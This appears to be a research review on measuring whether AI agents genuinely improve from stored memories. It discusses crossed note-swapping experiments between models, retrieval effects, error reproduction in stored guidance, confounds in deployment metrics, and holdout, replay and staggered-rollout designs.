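When each model read its own notes, Qwen beat Llama by 9.6 points. Qwen lost 13.3 points when it read Llama's notes instead, and Llama gained 9.9 when it read Qwen's. Qwen's lead came entirely from writing better notes. The writer effect was 11.6 points and the reader effect was −2.0, meaning Llama did slightly better when both models read the same notes.

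Averaging the two swaps would have hidden their opposite effects. Goyal and Ray had planned to test whether inherited notes lowered a model's score by more than 5 points on average. They found no such drop, because the gain in one direction cancelled the loss in the other.

They also measured where information was lost. Across all four combinations, the readers answered 41.6% of questions correctly. Accuracy rose to 45.2% when the researchers gave them the exact notes relevant to each question, so trouble searching the notes explained few of the errors. It rose to 91.9% when the researchers gave them the original event instead. The increase from 45.2% to 91.9% is 80% of the total shortfall from perfect accuracy, and it measures what the writers left out or garbled.

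The problem was mostly missing content rather than unfamiliar wording. In a preliminary check, Qwen's notes kept 85.6% of the evidence that the questions required, while Llama's kept 64.5% despite being longer. Having Qwen rewrite Llama's notes in its own style didn't help. When both models filled in a fixed set of fields instead of writing freely, changing the writer made almost no difference (0.04 points). The researchers designed those fields around these histories, so few real deployments will do as well.

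The experiment covers one pair of models, each with fewer than ten billion parameters. The histories were scripted and short enough to fit in both models' context windows. Neither model gathered the experience itself or had to use the notes for anything except answering factual questions. The 80% figure is good evidence of what these two models lost when writing notes, but it is not an estimate for working agents, which can also fail by never encountering the useful fact or by ignoring a good note.

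### Stronger models and other kinds of work

In *MemoryTax*, Peng (2026) similarly swapped memory stores between models, including GPT-4o-mini and the much stronger Claude Opus 5.5. Each model used two memory systems, Mem0 and Zep, to build stores from one long conversation, then answered 152 questions from its own stores and the other models'. Neither system uses a language model for retrieval, so changing the model that answered did not change how the system searched. The table gives the effects in percentage points, calculated from the published scores, with the higher-scoring model as B.

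| Experiment | Lead with own notes | Writer effect | Reader effect | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goyal and Ray | 9.6 | 11.6 | −2.0 | 3.4 |
| Peng, Mem0 | 17 | 11 | 6 | 0 |
| Peng, Zep | 44 | 32.5 | 11.5 | 19 |

Writing accounts for most of the lead in every row. The interaction with Zep is large because Opus scored only 2 points higher than GPT-4o-mini on the store GPT-4o-mini wrote (45% against 43%) but 21 points higher on the store Opus wrote (87% against 66%), so a strong reader can look ordinary when its notes are poor. *Probing Stability-Plasticity Tradeoffs in Agent Memory through Cognitive Experimental Paradigms* (2026) reports a similar pattern across six memory systems. The systems ranked almost identically with either of two readers, but the gap between the readers was zero on the lowest-scoring store and 15.6 points on the highest-scoring one.

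Peng used one conversation, with one store per writer in each system and one run per combination, so differences of a few points could be luck. GPT-4o-mini is also far older than Opus 5.5, and consecutive versions of a model should differ less. A newer model isn't always the better writer. All three readers scored 3 or 4 points lower with the Mem0 store that GPT-6 Luna built than with GPT-4o-mini's.

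Effects were much smaller when the memories contained advice instead of facts. Tan, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *What Makes Agent Memory Useful for Reliable Unanswerable Question Handling?*, had DeepSeek-V3.2 and Qwen3-235B exchange memories about when to answer a question and when to decline. Averaged over four memory methods, using DeepSeek's memories instead of Qwen's raised DeepSeek's score by 2.0 points and Qwen's by 1.6. Qwen scored 0.8 points lower with its own memories than with none, but 0.8 higher with DeepSeek's. If these small differences are real, a test with only Qwen's own notes would have wrongly suggested that Qwen can't use this kind of experience.

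In Kim, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *Memory Transfer Learning*, coding agents used memories from other kinds of programming work. The researchers excluded memories from the benchmark under test, so an agent could not look up an old solution. The best form of memory raised GPT-5-mini's average over six benchmarks by 3.7 points, counting a task as solved if any of three attempts succeeded. A separate comparison on three benchmarks, using single attempts, changed the writer:

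| Memories for GPT-5-mini | Average success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 51.5% |
| Written by DeepSeek V3.2 | 51.8% |
| Written by Qwen3-Coder | 52.8% |
| Written by GPT-5-mini | 54.3% |

GPT-5-mini and DeepSeek each did best with their own memories, but Qwen3-Coder gained 1.1 points with either its own or GPT-5-mini's. Models may do best with memories they wrote themselves. This pattern could also be chance, since each benchmark had at most 100 tasks and the results have no margins of error.

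The content of the memories matters more for the question of learning. Kim and colleagues had GPT-5 classify the cases where memory turned a failure into a success, and specific algorithms accounted for only 5.5% of the benefit. The rest was mostly working habits, such as inspecting the code first and testing a fix before submitting it. A capable model could probably have written much of that advice before its first task. Without a control in which the model does write its own advice beforehand, we can't tell how much of the 3.7 points came from experience and how much from reminding the model of what it already knew.

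### Changing only the search

Many memory systems find relevant notes with an embedding model, which turns each passage into a list of numbers so that software can match passages to a question by meaning. *MemDelta* (Wang, 2026) stored old conversations word for word and had GPT-4o-mini answer 500 questions, using the ten passages that best matched each one. Replacing only the embedding model raised accuracy from 47.2% to 53.4%. Accuracy was 3.2% with random passages and 2.2% without any memory, so almost all of the benefit came from finding relevant text.

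That 6.2-point change is large enough to reverse a conclusion. On 88 of the questions, the Mem0 memory system scored 72.7%, while searching the raw conversations scored 61.4% with the old embedding model and 73.9% with the new one. Mem0 therefore scored about 11 points higher or 1 point lower than raw search, depending on the embedding model. Similarly, a provider that upgrades its agent's model and search at the same time can report a larger gain from experience even if neither the notes nor the reader has improved.

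Wang also had the model keep its own notes on a scratchpad, and this scored 42%, compared with 47% for searching the raw text. These scores understate the difference, because the scratchpad was tested on 100 questions, most of them of an easy type, while the search was tested on all 500. Judging by its scores on each type, searching the raw text would have scored roughly 60% on the easier mix. The scratchpad held only 4,096 tokens for about 50 conversations, so its lower score may be due more to the size limit than to the quality of the model's notes. In *Continual Learning Bench*, GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 also gained less with a notepad than with their full history. Compaction summaries are also notes that have to leave things out, which may partly explain why the timing of compaction mattered so much in EBR-bench.

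But keeping everything is not best for every model that reads the notes. When Wang put the whole history into the context window, Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 14 points higher than with search, while Claude Sonnet scored 31 points lower. Sonnet often replied that the information was not in the conversation when it was. Those models are no longer current, but their opposite results are a good reason to test a form of memory with more than one model reading it.

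### Notes that repeat their own mistakes

Bad notes can also affect the experience an agent gathers next. Wang, Panaganti and Zhou (2026), in *More Memory, Worse Agents*, describe a cycle they call error reproduction. An agent writes down a mistaken rule and follows it on a later task. The record of that task contains the mistaken actions, and when the agent draws lessons from the record, it may write the same rule again. Deleting the original rule doesn't break the cycle, because the records it influenced are still there.

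One study compared agents that stored the guidance they wrote with agents that used it for one task and then discarded it, keeping only the records of past tasks. After ten rounds of experience in a simulated household, an agent built on Llama-4-Scout succeeded on 54.7% of new tasks if it discarded its guidance and 26.7% if it stored it. A simple agent without memory succeeded on 29.3%, so storing guidance eliminated any benefit of the experience. The difference was much smaller for the stronger Qwen3-Coder-Next, which succeeded on 96.0% if it discarded its guidance and 92.7% if it stored it, both far above the 70.4% it achieved without memory.

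This is good evidence that stored guidance can do harm, but weaker evidence for the cycle. Old rules might crowd out more useful text, or suit only the task that produced them. To look for the cycle directly, Wang and colleagues flagged rules that were associated with lower success when the agent retrieved them, then checked whether new rules derived from work done under a flagged rule were flagged more often. In most settings they were, by as much as 55 percentage points. Hard tasks could produce the same pattern, since an agent tends to fail on them whatever rule it uses, and the researchers say that the association does not establish a cause. A more direct test would be to plant a wrong rule in some runs, delete it after 20 tasks, and compare how often the agent rewrites it with how often the agent writes the same rule in runs that never contained it.

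Wang and colleagues tested the immediate effect of wrong notes. On 30 tasks with everyday apps, the same model succeeded 23% of the time without skills, 40% with correct skills and 20% with incorrect ones covering the same subjects. The difference between no skills and incorrect ones is a single task, so the experiment is stronger evidence that correct skills help than that incorrect ones hurt.

### Freezing notes before the test

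All of these comparisons require the notes to stay fixed during the test. If an agent keeps adding to its notes, its score can include a practice effect from earlier test tasks. In a crossed design, a reader that edits the notes also becomes one of their writers, and after a few tasks the two readers no longer have the same notes.

Wang and colleagues avoided this by alternating between practice and testing. In each of ten rounds, the agent could update its memory during 50 practice tasks. The researchers then froze the memory and tested the agent on separate tasks, so it could not reuse saved answers. Nothing from the test went back into the memory. Yang and colleagues added a safeguard by never showing the note writer the later question, since a writer that knows the question can put the answer in the notes.

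If the notes are frozen during the test, a wrong rule can mislead the agent on every task, while an agent that can edit its notes might correct the rule after the first failure. An experimenter can measure this effect by giving a second copy of the agent the same tasks in the same order and letting it keep editing its notes. The frozen copy's score measures how useful the notes were when the test began, and the difference between the two copies' scores measures how much the agent gains or loses by continuing to revise them.

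## Evidence from agents in real use

In a live deployment, users, requests, software and documents change from month to month, and any of these changes can raise the success rate of an agent that has learned nothing. Intercom, which sells a customer-service agent named Fin, reports that the average share of conversations Fin resolves has risen every month and is now 67%. Intercom attributes the rise to product development, though learning during deployment could produce the same pattern.

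### Other reasons for a rising success rate

Users get better at working with an agent. For *Economic Index report: Learning curves*, Anthropic (2026) sampled 1 million conversations from one week in February. People who had signed up at least six months earlier had successful conversations about 5 percentage points more often than newer users. The gap was about 3 points within the same narrow type of task, and about 4 after also adjusting for factors such as model and country. If practice explains the whole 5-point gap, the success rate at a company of beginners could rise by about that much without any change in the agent.

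The gap may have other causes. Anthropic acknowledges that early adopters may be more technical and that people who got poor results may have left. Claude itself judged which conversations succeeded. If a product stores information about its users over time, comparing long-standing and new users mixes the users' learning with the agent's.

An agent's average success rate can rise just because less successful users leave. Suppose 50 users succeed on 80% of their requests and another 50 on 40%, for an average of 60%. If half of the less successful users stop using the agent, the average rises to 67%, even though nobody who stayed does any better.

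The tasks given to agents also change. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) covers about 400,000 Claude Code sessions. Between October 2025 and April 2026, the share of sessions spent fixing broken code fell from 33% to 19%. If an agent succeeded on 50% of such sessions and 75% of all others, that shift alone would raise its overall success rate from 67% to 70%. Users' knowledge of the subject also mattered, as sessions in which the user seemed to be a novice ended in verified success 15% of the time, compared with 28% to 33% for users at an intermediate level or above.

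Providers sometimes change their products without changing the model. Cursor's agent Bugbot checks proposed code changes for bugs. Zhao, in *Bugbot now self-improves with learned rules*, reports that developers fixed 52% of the bugs it flagged in July 2025 and nearly 80% by the time Cursor let it learn from past reviews. The whole rise came from changes that Cursor's staff tested and released.

A product can also get worse and then recover. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* describes how, in March and April 2026, the company lowered the default amount of reasoning, introduced a bug that kept deleting the agent's earlier reasoning, and told the agent to write less. It had reversed or fixed all three changes by 20 April. A team that tracked the agent's success rate from March to May could have mistaken the recovery for learning.

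Finally, staff improve what the agent reads. *How Pupil Progress went from 55% to 75% Fin Resolution Rate* (Conor, 2025) describes a support team that rewrote its help centre for both people and Fin. The resolution rate rose by about 20 points in two months. The team also moved Fin to the front of its support process, which probably changed the questions Fin received, so the effect of the rewriting is uncertain.

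Several of these causes usually operate together. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that between August and December 2025, Claude Code's success rate on Anthropic staff's hardest tasks doubled, while human interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session. An agent learning its workplace could produce these changes, but Anthropic also released a new model, Claude Opus 4.5, in the same period, and users' habits change with experience. Among Claude Code users in general, newer users let the agent act without approval in about 20% of sessions, while the most experienced did so in over 40%.

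### Trials with developers

Randomised trials of AI tools avoid some of these problems, but the effect of users' experience has been hard to measure in them. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, ran one in early 2025. According to Willison, 16 developers worked on about 15 issues each, with AI randomly allowed or forbidden for each issue. More than half of the developers had never used Cursor, the main tool in the trial. Issues took 19% longer with AI (confidence interval 2% to 39%).

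*Reading the METR Productivity Study* (2026) describes a slowdown that lasted through developers' first 50 hours with Cursor and a speedup of around 25% after that, which suggested a long learning curve for users. However, the speedup came from a single developer, and a second developer later corrected their recorded experience. METR considered the analysis too small to support strong conclusions.

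METR (2026) then reported on a larger trial that began in August 2025, with 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. For the ten developers who had also taken part in the first trial, tasks took 18% less time with AI (interval from 38% less to 9% more). For the 47 new developers, tasks took 4% less time with AI (interval from 15% less to 9% more).

The change among the returning developers, from 19% slower to 18% faster, can't be credited to their experience, because the tools had also improved and the sample of tasks had changed. Between 30% and 50% of developers said they withheld some tasks because they did not want to risk doing them without AI. One developer completed none of the tasks assigned to the no-AI group. METR thinks these choices probably made AI look less helpful than it was, and calls the results an unreliable signal. In *I was one of the developers in the @METR_Evals study*,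 a participant in the first trial describes withholding important or daunting tasks, so some of this selection was present from the start.

Participants give up less in a trial that turns off only the agent's memory, because they keep the agent itself. They may still save certain tasks for a colleague whose agent remembers the project.

### Field tests of agent memory

The most relevant published test comes from GitHub, a site where developers store and review software. Its assistant, Copilot, saves facts about a repository (the collection of files for one project) and uses them in later work there. In *Building an agentic memory system for GitHub Copilot*, GitHub (2026) reports these results from live traffic:

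| Measure | Without memory | With memory |
|---|---|---|
| Copilot's proposed code changes that developers accepted | 83% | 90% |
| Positive feedback on Copilot's review comments | 75% | 77% |

In GitHub's tests, memory eliminated 7 of every 17 rejections, a normalised gain of 41%. This is good evidence that memory helped with coding, though its effect on reviews was much smaller. GitHub does not report the number of users or tasks, how long the tests ran, or the unit it randomised. It also doesn't report whether the gap widened as memories accumulated, so the results don't include a learning curve.

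GitHub reports p-values below 0.00001 for both differences. If the outcomes were independent, the p-value for the first difference would imply roughly 900 proposed changes in each group. But outcomes from one repository, like tasks within one run, are probably correlated. With 20 changes per repository and a correlation of 0.1 between them, a p-value of 0.00001 would rise to about 0.01. The adjusted p-value could still be far smaller, since GitHub gives only an upper limit.

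*MemUse* (Sumida, Inoue and Kawahara, 2026), a field experiment on conversation, found no gain in user satisfaction from more memory. Forty people talked to an AI diary companion over four months, in 1,872 sessions, each randomly assigned one of seven forms of memory. Accuracy on standard memory questions ranged from 19.7% to 70.1% across the seven forms, but user satisfaction with the other forms was within 0.06 standard deviations of satisfaction with the simplest. The satisfaction analysis used 1,270 sessions from 29 people.

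All seven versions had a summary of earlier conversations, so this result does not show that memory is useless. Memory also came up in only about 3.5% of sessions. When users referred to an earlier conversation, satisfaction was 0.56 standard deviations higher if the companion responded with knowledge of it than if it did not. Even if good memory caused that whole difference, a gain of that size in 3.5% of sessions would raise the overall average by only 0.02 standard deviations. A test of memory should therefore also report results for the tasks where earlier experience is relevant, chosen by a rule that does not depend on whether memory was on.

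Other published claims lack the information needed to judge them. Anthropic's *Built-in memory for Claude Managed Agents* reports Rakuten's claim that memory cut first-pass errors by 97%, but gives no control group, number of tasks or time period. For Bugbot's learned rules, Zhao gives only usage figures. More than 110,000 repositories had learning turned on, and Bugbot had generated more than 44,000 rules. That is about 0.4 rules per repository, so many of these repositories probably had none.

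### Keeping memory off for a random group

Activity logs can't replace an experiment. *Experimentation Is the Missing Evaluation Layer for Agent Memory* (Romitelli, 2026) gives the example of a skilled user who asks the agent to read a project's architecture notes. The user's skill also makes the task more likely to succeed, so the notes seem useful even if they contribute nothing, and more data makes the estimate of their effect more precise without correcting it.

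In a random holdout, a company keeps memory off for a randomly chosen group and compares it with everyone else over the same period. Model upgrades, better documentation and busy seasons affect both groups. The company should not randomise individual requests if they share one memory. *The Agent A/B Test Whose Variants Quietly Shared Long-Term Memory* (2026) describes a test in which a new version of an agent beat the old one by four points, then lost much of its lead after release. Both versions used the same memory store, so a note from one could improve the other's work the next day.

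Turning memory off for a random half of requests can still make its benefit look too small. Suppose memory raises the success rate from 60% to 70% when a whole project uses it, and an experimenter turns it off for half of the project's requests at random. When memory is on, the agent uses its notes to write clearer tests and documentation. These stay in the project and raise the success rate of the memory-off requests to 64%. Meanwhile, the memory store fills half as fast, so the memory-on requests reach only 68%. The measured gain is therefore 4 percentage points, while the true gain is 10.

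The company should therefore randomise whole projects, or whole teams if people move between projects. Copilot's memories stay within one repository, so a repository is the smallest sensible unit for Copilot. The comparison assumes that one group's memory does not affect the other group's work, and that teams don't drop out or withhold tasks because of their assignment. *Pitfalls of Long-Term Online Controlled Experiments* lists survivorship and selection among the dangers of long tests. Counting every team in its original group, including teams that stop using the agent, reduces these dangers.

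Detecting a rise from 50% to 60% takes about 387 sessions per group when comparing two groups. Romitelli's estimate of about 194 applies to comparing one group with a known rate. Randomising teams raises the requirement to about 1,120 sessions per group, or 56 teams, if each team has 20 sessions and the correlation within teams is 0.1. Many companies do not have 112 teams, but a provider with thousands of customers could easily run the test.

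Large companies already run experiments of this kind on AI assistants, though not on memory. *Generative AI in Action* (2026) describes a four-week test at Alibaba that randomised 5,940 customer-service workers, who handled 2.56 million chats. Alibaba gave the assistant to everyone the day after the test ended, which left no control group for measuring how the effect developed over several months.

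*Selling in the Wild* (2026) kept a control group for much longer. For 153 days, 10% or 20% of visitors to each of 100 shopping sites got no sales agent. Before the test, the researchers checked their random assignment over two months when no site had an agent, and 98 of the 100 sites passed. If an agent shares lessons across a whole site, a test of its memory would have to randomise sites rather than visitors.

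A holdout measures the total effect of turning memory on, including changes in how people behave. Users without memory may write longer prompts to supply missing background, which makes the agent's learning look smaller. Users' first reactions can also fade. *Novelty and Primacy* (2021) describes a Microsoft experiment in which people clicked a changed mail button on msn.com until they learned what it now did. *Experiment design and modeling for long-term studies in ads* (Hohnhold, O'Brien and Tang, 2015) describes a slower change at Google, where users become more or less likely to interact with search ads over time. To estimate users' learning separately, a company could briefly turn memory off for both groups at the end of the experiment. Any remaining difference would come from the users or from work the agent had left behind.

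### Replaying live tasks

Periodic replay applies the fresh-start control to a deployed agent. Each month, an experimenter saves a random sample of live tasks and the files as they were when each task began. Two copies of the agent attempt the tasks in a sandbox, one with its current memory and one without. Comparing the fresh copy with the original live result would be unfair because a user may have helped the live agent.

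This design assumes that the sandbox reproduces the task well enough and that the two copies differ only in their carried state. Using the same model version is not enough, because Claude Code's quality changed while its underlying models did not. The copies also need the same harness, instructions and reasoning settings. After a model upgrade, both should use the new model, and only one should be given the old notes.

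GitHub ran a similar test before its live experiment. Agents worked through old tasks to fill the memory, then reviewed later code changes. Memory raised precision (the share of the agent's findings that were correct) by 3% and recall (the share of real problems it found) by 4%. GitHub gives no sample size for this test either.

Replays need to be repeated because results vary by chance from run to run. *One Run Is Not Enough* (2026) tested whether reminding a small coding agent of its last finding helped it. On the first 48 tasks, the reminder seemed to add 6.3 points, but two runs without reminders also differed by that much. On 50 new tasks, the agent solved 18 with reminders and 23 without.

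The wording of live requests can bias a replay in favour of the copy with memory. A user who knows that the agent remembers last month's invoices may write only "do it the same way again". A fresh copy without that memory will fail, although the user would have explained the task to an agent that lacked it. An experimenter can add the missing explanation to both copies' instructions and report the results with and without it.

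### Staggered starts and interrupted time series

A company that wants every team to have memory eventually can turn it on for each team at a random date. In an invented example, an agent succeeds on 60% of tasks without memory, each month of memory adds 2 percentage points, and a model upgrade in March adds 8 points for every team.

| Memory starts in | January | February | March | April |
|---|---|---|---|---|
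| January | 62 | 64 | 74 | 76 |
| March | 60 | 60 | 70 | 72 |
| May | 60 | 60 | 68 | 68 |

The January teams rise 16 points to 76, but half of that rise comes from the upgrade. Comparing teams in April removes the effect of the upgrade and shows that four months of memory add 8 points and two months add 4.

The estimated effect of memory depends on which teams serve as the control. Between February and March, the teams that had just started using memory gained 10 points. The January teams also gained 10, so using them as the control would give an estimated effect of zero. The May teams, which did not have memory yet, gained 8, so the correct estimate is 2 points.

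A staggered start assumes that the start dates are unrelated to how teams would otherwise have improved, that teams do not change their behaviour in anticipation, and that memory does not spread between teams. It also assumes that other changes help teams with and without memory equally. A new model that makes better use of old notes would help teams with memory more, so the gap would grow in March without any extra experience.

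A company with only one team can use an interrupted time series. It records the success rate many times before and after turning memory on, extends the earlier trend, and compares the later results with that trend. Of the four designs, this one requires the strongest assumption, that the earlier trend would have continued without memory. For example, a team that turned on memory in Claude Code on 6 April 2026 would have credited memory with the effects of Anthropic's fixes on 7 and 10 April.

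Regular changes in the tasks can also mislead. In the June edition of its Economic Index, Anthropic (2026) found that personal use rose from about 35% of conversations on weekdays to nearly 50% at weekends. Tax questions were eight times as common just before the US filing deadline as on an average day in May. Comparing the same days of the week helps account for the weekly pattern, but accounting for an annual deadline requires data from earlier years or from a similar team whose agent has no memory.

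A new memory starts empty, so its benefit should build up slowly and may be hard to distinguish from an existing upward trend. Turning off a memory that has been filling for six months is a clearer test, because any benefit from reading it should disappear at once. Turning it back on should restore the benefit, and repeating this on random dates makes coincidence a less likely explanation. The pauses should be short because stored memories can expire. GitHub (2026) says in *Agentic memory for GitHub Copilot is in public preview* that memories expire after 28 days, so after a longer pause the agent could return to an empty store.
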